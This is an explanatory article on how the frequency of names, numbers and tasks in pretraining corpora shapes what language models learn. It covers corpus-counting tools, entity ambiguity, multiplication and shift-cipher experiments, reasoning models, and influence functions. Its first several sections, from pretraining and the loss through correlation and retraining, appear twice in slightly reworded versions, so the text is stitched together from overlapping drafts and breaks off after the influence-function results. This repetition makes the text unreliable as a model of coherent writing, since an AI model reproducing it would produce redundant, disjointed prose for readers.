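# How the frequency of text in pretraining data shapes what language models do and represent

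## What is counted in pretraining data, and how it is linked to a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world during pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses an enormous collection of text called the pretraining corpus. Some names and facts appear in that corpus hundreds of millions of times, and others only once. Over the past several years, researchers have counted these appearances and compared the counts with what models answer, copy, get wrong and encode internally. The comparisons depend a good deal on what the researchers count and on what else tends to rise and fall with the count.

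### Pretraining and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words; a long word such as "hippopotamus" is split into several. At each position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software compares that prediction with the token that actually followed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples of what a model can learn from this task. Completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature, and completing one about the square root of 4 requires arithmetic. A model that repeatedly encounters "he" after "The professor said that" may also learn to associate professors with men.

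Training aims to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for 1. The software averages the loss over a batch of text and calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output) would alter that average. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process with the next batch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 7 billion weights, each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. Pretraining covered 3.9 trillion tokens, or about 930,000 rounds of adjustment.

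The same improvement in prediction lowers the average loss more for a common pattern than for a rare one. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 predictions, of which 100 complete one pattern and one completes another, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25 in both cases. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the loss on each of these predictions by 0.69. This lowers the average loss over the batch by 0.0069 for the common pattern and by 0.000069, a hundredth as much, for the rare one.

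Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show how a pattern's frequency affects how fast it is learned in a toy problem where each pattern has its own weight. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest rule for adjusting weights, a weight's distance from its best value after *t* steps is (1 − απ)^*t* times its starting distance, where α is the step size and π is the pattern's share of the data. With α set to 1, the weight for a pattern that makes up 1% of the data covers about 63% of the distance in 100 steps, while the weight for a pattern that makes up 0.01% covers about 1%.

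Developers generally train language models with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the adjustment for each weight, so weights with persistently small gradients still move. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model both ways, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on common and rare tokens alike. So the averaging over training examples is a reason to expect frequency to matter, but we can't predict how much from that alone. Part of the effect that remains with Adam probably arises because most batches contain no example of a given rare thing.

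### Counts, shares and the long tail

Term frequency is the number of times a word, name or phrase appears in the pretraining corpus. Because a fact usually connects two terms, such as Dante and Florence, many studies instead count how often both appear in the same document, training sequence or window of text (co-occurrence). The choice of unit affects the count.

An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a given fact or passage, and each repeat counts separately. The number of exposures can differ from the number of times the fact or passage appears in the corpus. The OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens from a corpus of 3.9 trillion, so it processed some of the text more than once. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, report that the standard models in the Pythia family, from the research group EleutherAI, trained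 on about 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in their corpus, the Pile, so they did not process about a tenth of it. For that reason, they urge anyone who counts terms for these models to use the project's own data-loading software.

Counts of nearly anything in natural text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most, known as the long tail, are rare. In the idealised form, Zipf's law, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the OLMo 2 corpus and reports about 441 million mentions of China, 217 million of Germany, 212 million of France, 67 million of Brazil and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. China appears about 65 times as often as Luxembourg, and across 215 countries and territories, the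 most mentioned appears 8,600 times as often as the least mentioned. People are rarer still. In the sample of about a billion tokens that Chan and colleagues used for their own small models, the most mentioned person on their list appeared 9,598 times and the least mentioned did not appear at all.

A share, also called the mixing ratio, is the fraction of all training text that a kind of data makes up. For instance, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the OLMo 2 corpus, a share of just under 0.1%. The same count gives different shares in corpora of different sizes. A name with 1,000 mentions appears once per 10 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but once per billion in a corpus of 1 trillion. With batches as large as OLMo 2's, the model would process the name in every second or third batch of the smaller corpus but only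 about once in 240 batches of the larger. The total number of exposures is the same, but in the larger corpus the model's weights are updated on more unrelated text between mentions, a difference that the raw count doesn't show.

Researchers compare counts from the pretraining data with either the model's behaviour or its representations. A representation is the vector of numbers that stands for a word or passage at a given layer, one of the successive stages of the model's computation. If the developers have saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in training, researchers can track both behaviour and representations as the counts increase.

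### How researchers count, and where the counts err

Scanning a trillion tokens for each new question is impractical, so researchers rely on a few search tools. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built one for ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. One part scans an entire corpus and tallies features such as document length. The other is an index of which documents contain each word, so it can return the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The scans also showed that duplicates can make up much of a raw count. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, are duplicates, as are more than 60% of those in the Pile, whose makers deliberately included some sources several times.

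*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts exact phrases of any length using a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For "to be or not to be", the list has six positions, starting with the two where "be" begins and ending with the two where "to be" begins. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can calculate the count from the places of the first and last. With the list on disk, a count in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes under 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues have indexed 5 trillion tokens in all.

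Both tools count over a finished corpus. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often a model had processed a pair of terms, such as France and Paris, by each checkpoint. They wanted to know whether a simple linear map from one term to the other appears inside the model above some frequency. Their program, Batch Search, goes through the training batches in the order the model received them and records each appearance of the terms on a list. It counts a co-occurrence only when both terms fall in the same training sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms took roughly a day on 900 processors.

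Counting co-occurrences by sequence, rather than by document, makes sense because a model processes one sequence at a time, and developers cut long documents into many. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens. A count by document treats any two terms in it as co-occurring, even if they are a thousand pages apart. In practice, such cases distort the counts little. Merullo and colleagues compared their counts by sequence with those from a document index of the same corpus and found a correlation of 0.99, with the document counts about 6% higher.

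Names cause more trouble than document boundaries do. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Buffalo", which can mean a city, an animal or an American football team. A page about the team may also call it "the Bills" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses those mentions. Adding known aliases to the search made the results worse, because some aliases usually refer to something else. Those on record for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light", which most writers use for Paris. To measure these errors, the researchers annotated all of English Wikipedia with software that identifies which person, place or thing each phrase refers to, and trained models on it. Another language model then judged whether retrieved passages were about the right entity. As more passages were retrieved per entity, the proportion of correct ones fell to 84%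 for a case-sensitive search on the full name and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases. With the annotations, it stayed at 97% or above. Few corpora have such annotations, however, and merging aliases by hand, as Chan and colleagues did for "U.S.A." and "United States", is safest for names as distinctive as those of countries.

A passage that contains both terms does not always state the fact that links them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) checked this by hand in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of 300 trivia questions, they read a random document that mentioned both the subject and the answer. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful. Co-occurrence is therefore a noisy proxy, and a count of 1,000 is better read as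 a few hundred statements of the fact. It can still rank facts from common to rare, provided the noise is about the same at every frequency. The proxy is weaker beyond plain facts. Merullo and colleagues point out that a model could learn what a historian is from many passages that never pair the word with "researching history".

### Open and closed corpora

Outsiders need the training text to do any of this, but many companies release only a model's weights, which are enough to run the model. A fully open release includes the training data, the code and usually many checkpoints. Pythia offers 16 models of up to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. All of them received their data in the same order, so a researcher can trace any checkpoint back to the exact text that preceded it. OLMo extends this to larger models and more recent training methods. Training datasets also keep growing,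 and the newer Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

For closed models, the best available substitute for counting the training data is an estimate from another corpus. Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about even the size and sources of their data. When Kandpal and colleagues wanted to include GPT-3, they took counts from OpenWebText, a much smaller open corpus, scaled them up to the presumed size of GPT-3's data, and put the results in an appendix with a warning. Such estimates are reasonable because web corpora resemble each other. When five open corpora were compared by how many documents were relevant to each trivia question, the rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one is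 therefore most likely rare in the others, and probably in a closed model's corpus too. But nobody outside the company can check how many duplicates its developers removed, which sources they repeated, when in training a passage appeared, or whether a particular document was included, so claims about thresholds or exact exposures apply only to open models.

### Correlation and retraining

Most of the evidence is observational. Studies relate counts in a corpus to the behaviour of a finished model, or of its checkpoints, without changing the data. The weakness of this method is that frequent things differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency. Writers describe a famous person in more ways, which gives the model more phrasings to learn from. A famous person is also more likely to have a long encyclopedia article, and OLMo 2's developers used Wikipedia twice, the second time in a short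 late stage of higher-quality text. Pages about France mention the Louvre and the Seine as well as Paris, and any of these may help a model name the capital.

Some of these differences are measurable. Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, Gottesman and colleagues found that the ones their model answered correctly had appeared more often with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or nickname. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by giving them to people, whose accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The people had the relevant passage in front of them and the models did not, so I would give this result little weight without their retraining result.

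## What is counted in pretraining data, and how it is linked to a model

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world in a first phase of training, called pretraining, when it is trained on an enormous collection of text called the pretraining corpus. Some names and facts appear in that corpus hundreds of millions of times, others once. For the past several years, researchers have counted these appearances and compared the counts with what models answer, copy, get wrong and encode internally. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers count and on what else tends to rise and fall with the count.

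### Pretraining and the loss

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words; a long word such as "hippopotamus" is split into several. At each position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software compares that prediction with the token that followed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples of what a model can learn from this. Completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature, and completing one about the square root of 4 requires arithmetic. A model trained on many sentences in which "he" follows "The professor said that" may also learn to associate professors with men.

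Training aims to reduce the loss, which is a measure of the model's error. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The software averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output) would alter that average, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It then repeats the process with the next batch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports the batch size and the amount of training data for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 3.9 trillion tokens, in batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each.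 Each batch therefore held about 4.2 million tokens, which works out at about 930,000 updates to the weights over the whole of pretraining.

The average loss falls more when a model improves on a common pattern than when it improves equally on a rare one. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 predictions in a batch complete one pattern and only one completes another, and that the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25 in both cases. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the loss on each of these predictions by 0.69. This lowers the average loss by 0.0069 for the common pattern, a hundred times the reduction of 0.000069 for the rare one.

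In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) work out the consequence in a toy problem where each pattern has its own weight. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest rule for adjusting weights, a weight's distance from its best value shrinks to (1 − απ)^*t* of its starting value after *t* steps, where α is the step size and π is the pattern's share of the data. With α set to 1, 100 steps close about 63% of the distance for a pattern that makes up 1% of the data, but only about 1% for a pattern that makes up 0.01%.

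However, developers generally train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the adjustment for each weight, so weights with persistently small gradients still move. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with each method, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on common and rare tokens alike. Averaging is therefore a reason to expect frequency to matter, but it can't by itself predict how much. Part of the remaining effect probably arises because most batches contain no example of a given rare thing.

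### Counts, shares and the long tail

Term frequency is the number of times a word, name or phrase appears in the pretraining corpus. Because a fact usually connects two terms, such as Dante and Florence, many studies instead count co-occurrence, which is how often both terms appear in the same document, training sequence or window of text.

An exposure is one occasion in training on which the model processes a given fact or passage, repeats included. The number of exposures can differ from the number of times the fact or passage appears in the corpus. The OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, but its corpus holds only 3.9 trillion, so it processed some of the text more than once. The standard models in Pythia, a family from the research group EleutherAI, processed only part of their corpus. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia*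 that the corpus, the Pile, contains 334 billion tokens and that these models trained on about 300 billion, leaving about a tenth of the text unused. They therefore urge anyone who counts terms for these models to use the project's own data-loading software.

Words and names in natural text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. In the idealised form, Zipf's law, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. The rare items make up the long tail. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the OLMo 2 corpus and found about 441 million mentions of China, 217 million of Germany, 212 million of France, 67 million of Brazil and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. China appears about 65 times as often as Luxembourg, and across 215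 countries and territories, the most mentioned appears 8,600 times as often as the least mentioned. Individual people are mentioned even less often than countries. In the sample of about a billion tokens that Chan and colleagues used for their small models, the most mentioned person on their list appeared 9,598 times and the least mentioned never appeared.

A share, or mixing ratio, is the fraction of all training text that a kind of data makes up. For instance, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the OLMo 2 corpus, a share of just under 0.1%. The same count gives different shares in corpora of different sizes. A name with 1,000 mentions appears once per 10 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but once per billion in a corpus of 1 trillion. With batches as large as OLMo 2's, the model would process the name in every second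 or third batch of the smaller corpus but only about once in 240 batches of the larger. The total number of exposures is the same, but in the larger corpus more of the other text updates the model's weights between one mention and the next, a difference that a raw count doesn't show.

Researchers compare counts from the pretraining data with either the model's behaviour or its representations. A representation is the vector of numbers inside the model that stands for a word or passage at a given layer, one of the successive stages of the model's computation. If the developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in training, researchers can track both behaviour and representations as the counts increase.

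### How researchers count, and where the counts err

Nobody can read a trillion tokens for each new question, so researchers rely on a few search tools. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built one for ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. One part scans an entire corpus and tallies features such as document length. The other is an index of which documents contain each word, so it can count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The scans also showed that duplicates can make up much of a raw count. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, are duplicates, as are more than 60% of those in the Pile, whose makers deliberately included some sources several times.

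*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is a search engine that counts exact phrases of any length. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For "to be or not to be", the list has six positions, starting with the two where the text begins with "be" and ending with the two where it begins with "to be". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last to count them. With the list on disk, a count in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes under 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues have indexed 5 trillion tokens in all.

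Both tools count over a finished corpus. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead count how often a model has processed a pair such as France and Paris by each checkpoint. They wanted to know whether a simple linear map from one term to the other appears inside the model above some frequency. Their program, Batch Search, scans the training batches and records each appearance of the listed terms. It counts a co-occurrence only when both terms fall in the same training sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms took 900 processors roughly a day.

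Counting co-occurrences within a training sequence reflects what a model processes more closely than counting them within a document, because developers cut long documents into many sequences and the model processes each one separately. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens, and a count by document treats any two terms in it as co-occurring, even if they are a thousand pages apart. In practice, such cases distort the counts little. Merullo and colleagues compared their sequence counts with those from a document index of the same corpus and found a correlation of 0.99, with the document counts about 6% higher.

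Names cause more trouble than document boundaries do. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of "Buffalo", which can mean a city, an animal or an American football team. A page about the team may also call it "the Bills" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses those mentions. Adding known aliases to the search made matters worse, because aliases can be ambiguous too. Those recorded for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light", which many writers use for Paris.

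To measure how often text searches return the wrong passages, the researchers annotated all of English Wikipedia with software that identifies which person, place or thing each phrase refers to. They then had a language model judge whether retrieved passages were about the intended entity. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the proportion of correct ones fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the full name and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases. With their annotations, it stayed at 97% or above. Few corpora have such annotations, however. Merging aliases by hand, as Chan and colleagues did for "U.S.A." and "United States", is safest for distinctive names, such as those of countries.

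A passage that contains both terms may also not state the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, checked this by hand for 300 trivia questions. For each question, they read a random document that their software had linked to both the subject and the answer. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% contained nothing useful. On that evidence, 1,000 co-occurrences may amount to a few hundred statements of the fact. The count can still rank facts from common to rare, provided the share of co-occurrences that state the fact is about the same for common and rare facts. It is a weaker guide to knowledge other than plain facts. Merullo and colleagues point out that a model could learn what a historian is from many passages that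 never pair the word with "researching history".

### Open and closed corpora

Counting requires access to the training text, but many companies release only a model's weights, so outsiders can run the model but can't count what it was trained on. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and usually many checkpoints. Pythia offers 16 models of up to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. The models in each half of the suite received the same data in the same order, so a researcher can identify the exact text a model had seen by any checkpoint. OLMo extends this to larger models and more recent training methods. The amount of training data keeps growing, and the newer Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

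For closed models, researchers usually guess the counts from another corpus. Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about their data, even its size and sources. To include GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues took counts from OpenWebText, a much smaller open corpus, and scaled them up to the presumed size of GPT-3's data. They put the results in an appendix with a warning.

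Counts from an open corpus can be a reasonable guess at those in a secret one, because large text corpora resemble each other. When five open corpora were compared by how many documents were relevant to each trivia question, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one is most likely rare in the others, and so probably in a secret corpus too. But nobody outside the company that trained a model can determine the model's exact exposure to a text, because they can't check how many duplicates the developers removed, which sources they repeated, when in training a passage came up, or whether a particular document was included.

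### Correlation and retraining

Most of the evidence is observational. Studies relate counts in a corpus to the behaviour of a finished model, or of its checkpoints, without changing the data. The weakness of this evidence is that frequent things differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency. Writers describe a famous person in more ways, which gives the model more phrasings to learn from. A famous person is also more likely to have a long encyclopedia article, and OLMo 2's developers used Wikipedia twice, the second time in a short late stage devoted to better text. Pages about France mention the Louvre and the Seine as well as Paris, and any of these may help a model name the capital.

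Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, Gottesman and colleagues found that the ones their model answered correctly had appeared more often with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or a nickname. Kandpal and colleagues found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things are not simply harder. The comparison is a little unfair, since the people could read the background text and the models had to rely on memory.

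An interventional study changes the training data, trains again and compares the results. Kandpal and colleagues also did this, deleting the documents relevant to certain questions, and accuracy fell most on the questions that had many such documents. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia's training with mostly feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, and measured less gender bias on a targeted test. Retraining is expensive, which is why Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about their own results. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) spreads the expense by running many controlled experiments within a single training run of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens.

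Even when researchers can afford to retrain a model, it is hard to change only the counts. Kandpal and colleagues deleted about 30% of the corpus, so their second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. To make every country appear equally often, Chan and colleagues had to select different passages, which also changed the subject matter. For example, text about United States politics could be replaced by text about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

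## Arithmetic and reasoning with common and rare terms

Arithmetic is a useful test of how much frequency matters, because a correct method for multiplying two numbers works for any pair. A model can't work out an obscure politician's birthday if no training document gave the date, but it could work out 23 × 18 without having seen that product in training. If its accuracy still depends on how often people write 23, then it either lacks a correct method or applies one unreliably.

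### Multiplying by common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. They counted every integer of up to six digits that appeared in the Pile with a space on either side, and counted two terms as co-occurring when both fell within a window of five words. They then gave the model about 5,000 multiplication problems, each multiplying a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. Each prompt also contained up to 16 solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting.

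The main measure is the performance gap, the average accuracy on problems with the most common tenth of terms minus the average on problems with the rarest tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, and the gap between common and rare first numbers was 77.6 percentage points. Ranking the problems by how often the first number appears near the correct answer widened the gap to 89.9 points. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between the neighbouring numbers 23 and 24. The "rare" numbers in this test still appear in the Pile millions of times, so the model was trained on many examples of them as words.

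Addition gave a smaller gap, 16.8 points, but the model got 88.2% of those problems right, which left less room for a gap. When the model converted hours to minutes, its accuracy rose from 19.4% with two solved examples to 42.8% with 16, while the gap grew from 58 points to 80. So the extra examples helped mostly with numbers that often appear next to the word "hours". The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples, the model got every one of those problems right, so the gap disappeared.

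Long multiplication reduces 23 × 18 to single-digit products and a few additions, and the same table of products works for every other pair. Someone using this procedure may make more mistakes when there are more digits to carry, but how often 23 appears on the web makes no difference. A model that has memorised many separate products would be more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones, since it would have memorised more of the common products. A model that applies a real procedure to imprecise internal representations of rare numbers would show the same gap. The gap is therefore clearer evidence against a reliable procedure than for memorisation. Razeghi and colleagues treat the absence of a gap as a condition that a reasoning model should probably meet, but not as proof of reasoning.

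They make no causal claim, and ease of multiplication is a serious confound. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in pretraining corpora. The test uses about a hundred first numbers, so the most common tenth is only about ten numbers, probably including several, such as 2 and 10, that are easy to multiply by under any method. The comparison of 23 with 24 mostly avoids this problem, but it is only one pair.

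### Three kinds of frequency in a cipher

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, handled the confound better by comparing tasks that are equally hard in principle. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, varying how common the task was and how probable the input and the correct output were as text. Because these models' training data is secret, they estimated how common each task was from open corpora such as C4, a collection of web text, and used GPT-2, an older model, to estimate the probability of sentences.

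The shift cipher is their clearest case. To encode a message, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "png". Decoding reverses this. The procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some far more often than others. Online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. A shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example.

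GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of ordinary sentences when each letter had been shifted by 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With every other shift it decoded less than 3%. A person who can count back one letter and three letters can also count back two, so difficulty can't explain the pattern. Among the three common shifts, GPT-4 was least accurate with 13, even though 13 is the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of forum posts and textbook explanations than C4 does.

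To vary the probability of the output, the experiment used 100 sentences from a news site and two less probable versions of each. One version replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and the other also shuffled the words. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| What varies | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Task: decoding with a shift of 13 or of 2 | 51% | 2% |
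| Output: decoding to an ordinary or a shuffled sentence, shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Input: encoding an ordinary or a shuffled sentence, shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

Output probability matters even though each coded message has only one correct decoding. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well the candidate text fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely it is as ordinary writing. A model that had mastered the cipher would give every wrong candidate a first factor of zero, so the second would not matter. But if the model is unsure, and the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by only two to one, while "own" is a hundred times as likely at that point in the sentence, the combined odds are fifty to one for "own". GPT-4 made this kind of mistake, writing "own" when the correct text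 ended in "a bridge of their owl". With a shift of 10, where it could barely decode the cipher at all, it sometimes produced famous quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

The probability of the input affects accuracy less than the probability of the output does. When a cipher shifts letters by 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because 13 is half of 26. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when decoding gibberish into English and 21% when encoding English into gibberish, so its accuracy followed the probability of the output. Input probability matters much more when the task requires a stored fact about the input, such as the birthday of a little-known person.

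GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often, with 32%. Sorting backwards is not hard in itself, since GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% when sorting numbers into ascending and descending order, which texts mention about equally often. In another task, the model had to count the items in a list. It was much more accurate for lengths that people write often, such as 30, than for their immediate neighbours, even though the average length was the same. This removes the confound of size from the multiplication result, but it doesn't show that frequency caused all of that gap.

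### Models trained to reason

These tests used prompts that asked for the answer directly. Later models write out intermediate steps first, which can help them complete a procedure that they can't do in one go. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems in a hidden chain of thought.

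The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared in o1, which scored about the same on common and rare versions of all five tasks the researchers tested, partly because it scored so high on both. When the researchers made the tasks harder, some of the difference returned. For instance, o1 was better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order once every word on the list began with "i". It also wrote more hidden text for some rare tasks. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second letters.

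Output probability still had a large effect on o1. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations, both speculative because OpenAI hides the chain of thought. The model may be biased toward probable text as it writes each step, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had found in models whose chain of thought is visible. Or it may compare several lines of reasoning and favor those that end in more plausible sentences.

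The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is patchier. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on the cipher with a shift of 12. Its best score was 36% on natural text and 20% on random strings. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that writes better task instructions, and on the cipher it helped more with uncommon shifts. A likely reason is that the new instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. If so, the prompt supplied a procedure that the model had rarely encountered in training.

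Many of the old tests are now too easy to reveal a frequency effect, because accuracy can't vary with frequency when a model is always right. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) included a letter-counting task for six models. Pooled accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with reasoning set high, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting.

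The frequency effect does appear on harder material. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models in 27 configurations on Dutch word puzzles in which several clues lead to one answer. The answer's frequency in Dutch news text had a rank correlation of 0.45 with average accuracy, while the frequency of the rarest clue had almost no correlation. This matches the difference between output and input in the cipher, but it is weaker evidence because a common word is often a sensible guess in a puzzle, and a human solver might also favor one. Neither of these 2026 studies repeats the controlled cipher comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in the strongest current models.

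### Which documents an answer draws on

All of this work uses a model's mistakes to infer what it learned. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates which training documents made a given answer more likely. Measuring a document's effect exactly would require deleting it, retraining the model and seeing how the probability of the answer changes. This is impractical for millions of documents, so the paper uses influence functions, which estimate the change without retraining.

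The method starts from an answer that the model has already written, including any intermediate steps. First, software calculates how the log-probability of that answer would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Next, it calculates how each training document would push those weights if it counted a little more in training. The last step corrects for the rest of the corpus, since a weight that many other documents hold firmly in place will move less. In symbols, the influence of a document *x* is

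−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

where θ stands for the weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L* is the loss on the document, and **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. A score of 1 means an estimated rise of 1 in the log-probability of the answer. For a model with 7 billion weights, **H** would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so in practice researchers approximate it heavily.

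Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, sampled across pretraining, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple mathematics, such as computing (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Missing answers in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but ranked lower. The top documents usually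 showed similar calculations with other numbers, or gave the method as a formula or code.

In these rankings, a document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others too, whereas documents that helped with one factual question were mostly irrelevant to the next. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this overlap. Relative to the length and difficulty of the answer, each document also contributed less when the model was reasoning than when it was recalling a fact.

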